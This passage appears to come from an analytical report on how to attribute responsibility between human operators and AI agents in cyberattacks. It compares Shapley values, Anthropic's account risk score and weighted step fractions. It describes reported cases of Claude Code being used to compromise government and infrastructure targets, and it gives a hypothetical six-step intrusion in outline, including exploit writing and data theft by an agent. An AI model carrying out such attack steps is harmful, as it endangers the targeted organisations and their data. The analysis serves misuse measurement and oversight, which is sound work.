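The chances in this formula are hard to estimate. An evaluator can measure v(AI) by running the agent alone against a copy of the target, much as AISI does on its ranges, but the evaluator still gives the agent a target and a goal. If "alone" means that the agent gets neither from anyone, v(AI) is zero, and the AI's share in the example falls from 60 to 45 percent.

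The AI's share also depends on the time limit, because a shorter limit makes the AI's speed count for more. The human alone might have a 1 percent chance of success in ten hours but 60 percent in three months. If the other two chances stay the same, the AI's share is 65 percent with the ten-hour limit and 35 percent with the three-month limit.

The analyst must also decide who counts as a participant. If one human and one AI are both indispensable, each gets half the credit, but if the human side has two indispensable people, the AI gets a third. If nine indispensable AI agents work with one indispensable person, the AI side gets 90 percent. Treating each necessary step as a participant gives the same result as an unweighted count of steps. For a question about humans and AI, it is best to treat each side as a single participant.

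A share of one half is also ambiguous, because each side gets half both when neither could succeed without the other and when either could easily have succeeded alone. An analyst should therefore publish the chances of success along with the shares.

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defends Shapley shares as fair and consistent. They are fair because responsibility reflects contribution, and consistent because a participant's share doesn't fall when its influence grows. But *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) notes that whoever contributes more to a task may get more of the blame, which can conflict with intuitions about responsibility. If an operator orders an attack on a hospital and a better model lowers their share from 40 to 20 percent, they are no less to blame. The Shapley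 value reasonably measures contribution to success, but a court would need other grounds for assigning guilt.

### Anthropic's risk score

Anthropic's risk score, from its study of 832 banned accounts, assesses AI misuse without counting steps. Guru and colleagues add up three components:

| Component | Maximum | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 35 | The actor's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, and any intelligence about them |
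| Vulnerability | 35 | How far the model could enable the harm, and how risky the interface is |
| Impact | 30 | Actual or potential consequences of the AI's involvement |

"Vulnerability" here means the model's contribution, not a flaw in the victim's software. Interfaces that can automate actions, such as Claude Code, score highest.

Traditional risk formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so the risk is zero if any of them is zero. Guru and colleagues chose to add their components instead, so that a case would still stand out when one was missing or unclear. Suppose an actor uses Claude to write working malware but hasn't yet attacked anyone, and gets 30 points for threat, 30 for the model's contribution and none for impact. Multiplying these scores would give zero, but adding them gives 60, so an investigator can still notice the actor before an attack.

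Anthropic didn't publish the component scores behind GTG-1002's total score of 100, but the three maximums add up to 100, so the group must have scored at or near the maximum on each. Such scores fit the case, in which a state-backed group with clear intent used Claude Code to compromise government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries.

The formula has no separate component for how agents link techniques together, although Guru and colleagues explained the score that way. The use of Claude Code can't explain why GTG-1002 stood out either, since 80 percent of the actors in the study misused it. The difference must come mostly from how the classifiers and investigators assessed the other factors.

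Guru and colleagues acknowledge that the score measures how concerning a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. It also doesn't measure the AI's share of the work. A more skilled operator gets more threat points, even if that skill means the human did more and the AI did less. Two groups with the same skill, model and impact could get the same score even if agents performed 90 percent of one group's steps and 30 percent of the other's.

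The score is more useful than a step fraction for deciding which accounts to investigate first, because it doesn't require a complete list of steps. But it still depends on how its components are weighted. Suppose one actor gets 35, 10 and 20 points on the three components and another gets 15, 35 and 10. The first actor leads by 65 to 60, but doubling the points for the second component, the model's contribution, puts the other actor ahead by 95 to 75.

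Guru and colleagues tested one such change by removing technical sophistication from the score. The six highest-scoring actors stayed in the same order, and the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.96 across all 832 accounts. Anyone who publishes a weighted step fraction could run the same kind of check.

### One intrusion under several weights

The hypothetical intrusion below has six steps and succeeds 90 percent of the time if the attackers can take all of them. The last column shows how much the chance of success falls if they can't take that step but can look for an alternative.

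| Step | Who | Skilled person's time | Fall in chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Map the company's public machines | Agent | 60 minutes | 0.2 |
| 2. Write an exploit for its mail server | Agent | 600 minutes | 0.3 |
| 3. Trick the help desk into resetting an administrator's password | Operator | 15 minutes | 0.7 |
| 4. Search the network for the customer database | Agent | 120 minutes | 0.4 |
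| 5. Notice that the agent has found a decoy, and redirect it | Operator | 5 minutes | 0.8 |
| 6. Copy out the real database | Agent | 20 minutes | 0.9 |

Writing the exploit took 73 percent of the time but has only 9 percent of the criticality weight, because the attackers could probably have got in another way. Spotting the decoy took less than 1 percent of the time but has 24 percent of the criticality weight.

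| Method | AI's share |
|---|---|
| Plain count | 67% |
| Weighted by time | 98% |
| Weighted by fall in chance of success | 55% |
| Weighted by time multiplied by that fall | 95% |
| Irreversible steps only (step 6) | 100% |
| Shapley value | 47% |

The Shapley value depends on the assumption that the agent alone would succeed 5 percent of the time and the operator alone 10 percent. The 98 percent figure is the best measure of how much labour the AI saved. The agent's 5 percent chance of success alone is more informative than any of the shares about whether the operator could have been replaced.

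### Choosing weights to get a result

A reporter who can choose any positive weights can make the AI's share almost anything between 0 and 100 percent, as long as the AI and the humans each performed at least one step. Limiting the weights limits the result. If no step can count more than R times as much as any other, the share lies between two bounds:

A / (A + RH) ≤ F ≤ RA / (RA + H)

The lower bound gives every human step the largest weight and every AI step the smallest, and the upper bound does the reverse. The table applies the formula to the six-step intrusion and to Anthropic's exploitation example, which has 14 AI actions and two human ones.

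| Largest weight ÷ smallest | Six-step intrusion | Anthropic's exploitation example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain count) | 67% | 87.5% |
| 2 | 50–80% | 78–93% |
| 5 | 29–91% | 58–97% |
| 10 | 17–95% | 41–99% |

An honest reporter can still end up near one end of the range. A firm that sells protection against AI attacks may sincerely believe that writing exploits is the most important step, while an AI developer may sincerely believe that the human decisions matter most. Each can defend its weights, but readers who see only the final percentage can't tell how much it depends on those weights.

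Publishing the raw counts and the results for a range of weights would largely fix this, though it wouldn't correct a bad list of steps. Readers could apply their own weights and see whether a claim such as "AI did most of the work" holds for all reasonable weights or only for the reporter's.

If all the AI's steps have one weight and all the human steps another, the AI's share falls to half when each human step counts A/H times as much as each AI step. That ratio is 2 in the six-step intrusion and 7 in Anthropic's example. Readers of Anthropic's report can ask whether reviewing the findings and approving a break-in each mattered more than seven of Claude's tasks.
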